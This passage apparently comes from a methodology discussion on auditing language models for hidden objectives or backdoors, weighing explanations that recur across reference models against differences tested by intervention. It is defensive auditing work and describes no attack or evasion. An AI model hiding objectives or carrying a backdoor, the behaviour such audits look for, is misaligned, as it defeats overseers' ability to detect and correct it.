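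It is reasonable to prefer the recurring explanation when answering the researchers' question. It is also reasonable for a question about one model if the model's training is not known to differ from that of the reference models and direct tests are inconclusive. In an audit for hidden objectives or backdoors, the model's training often is known to differ, because unusual training is a common reason for suspicion. The auditor can still reasonably treat recurring structure as background if the comparison models are unlikely to contain the mechanism in question and the auditor tests the remaining differences by intervention.
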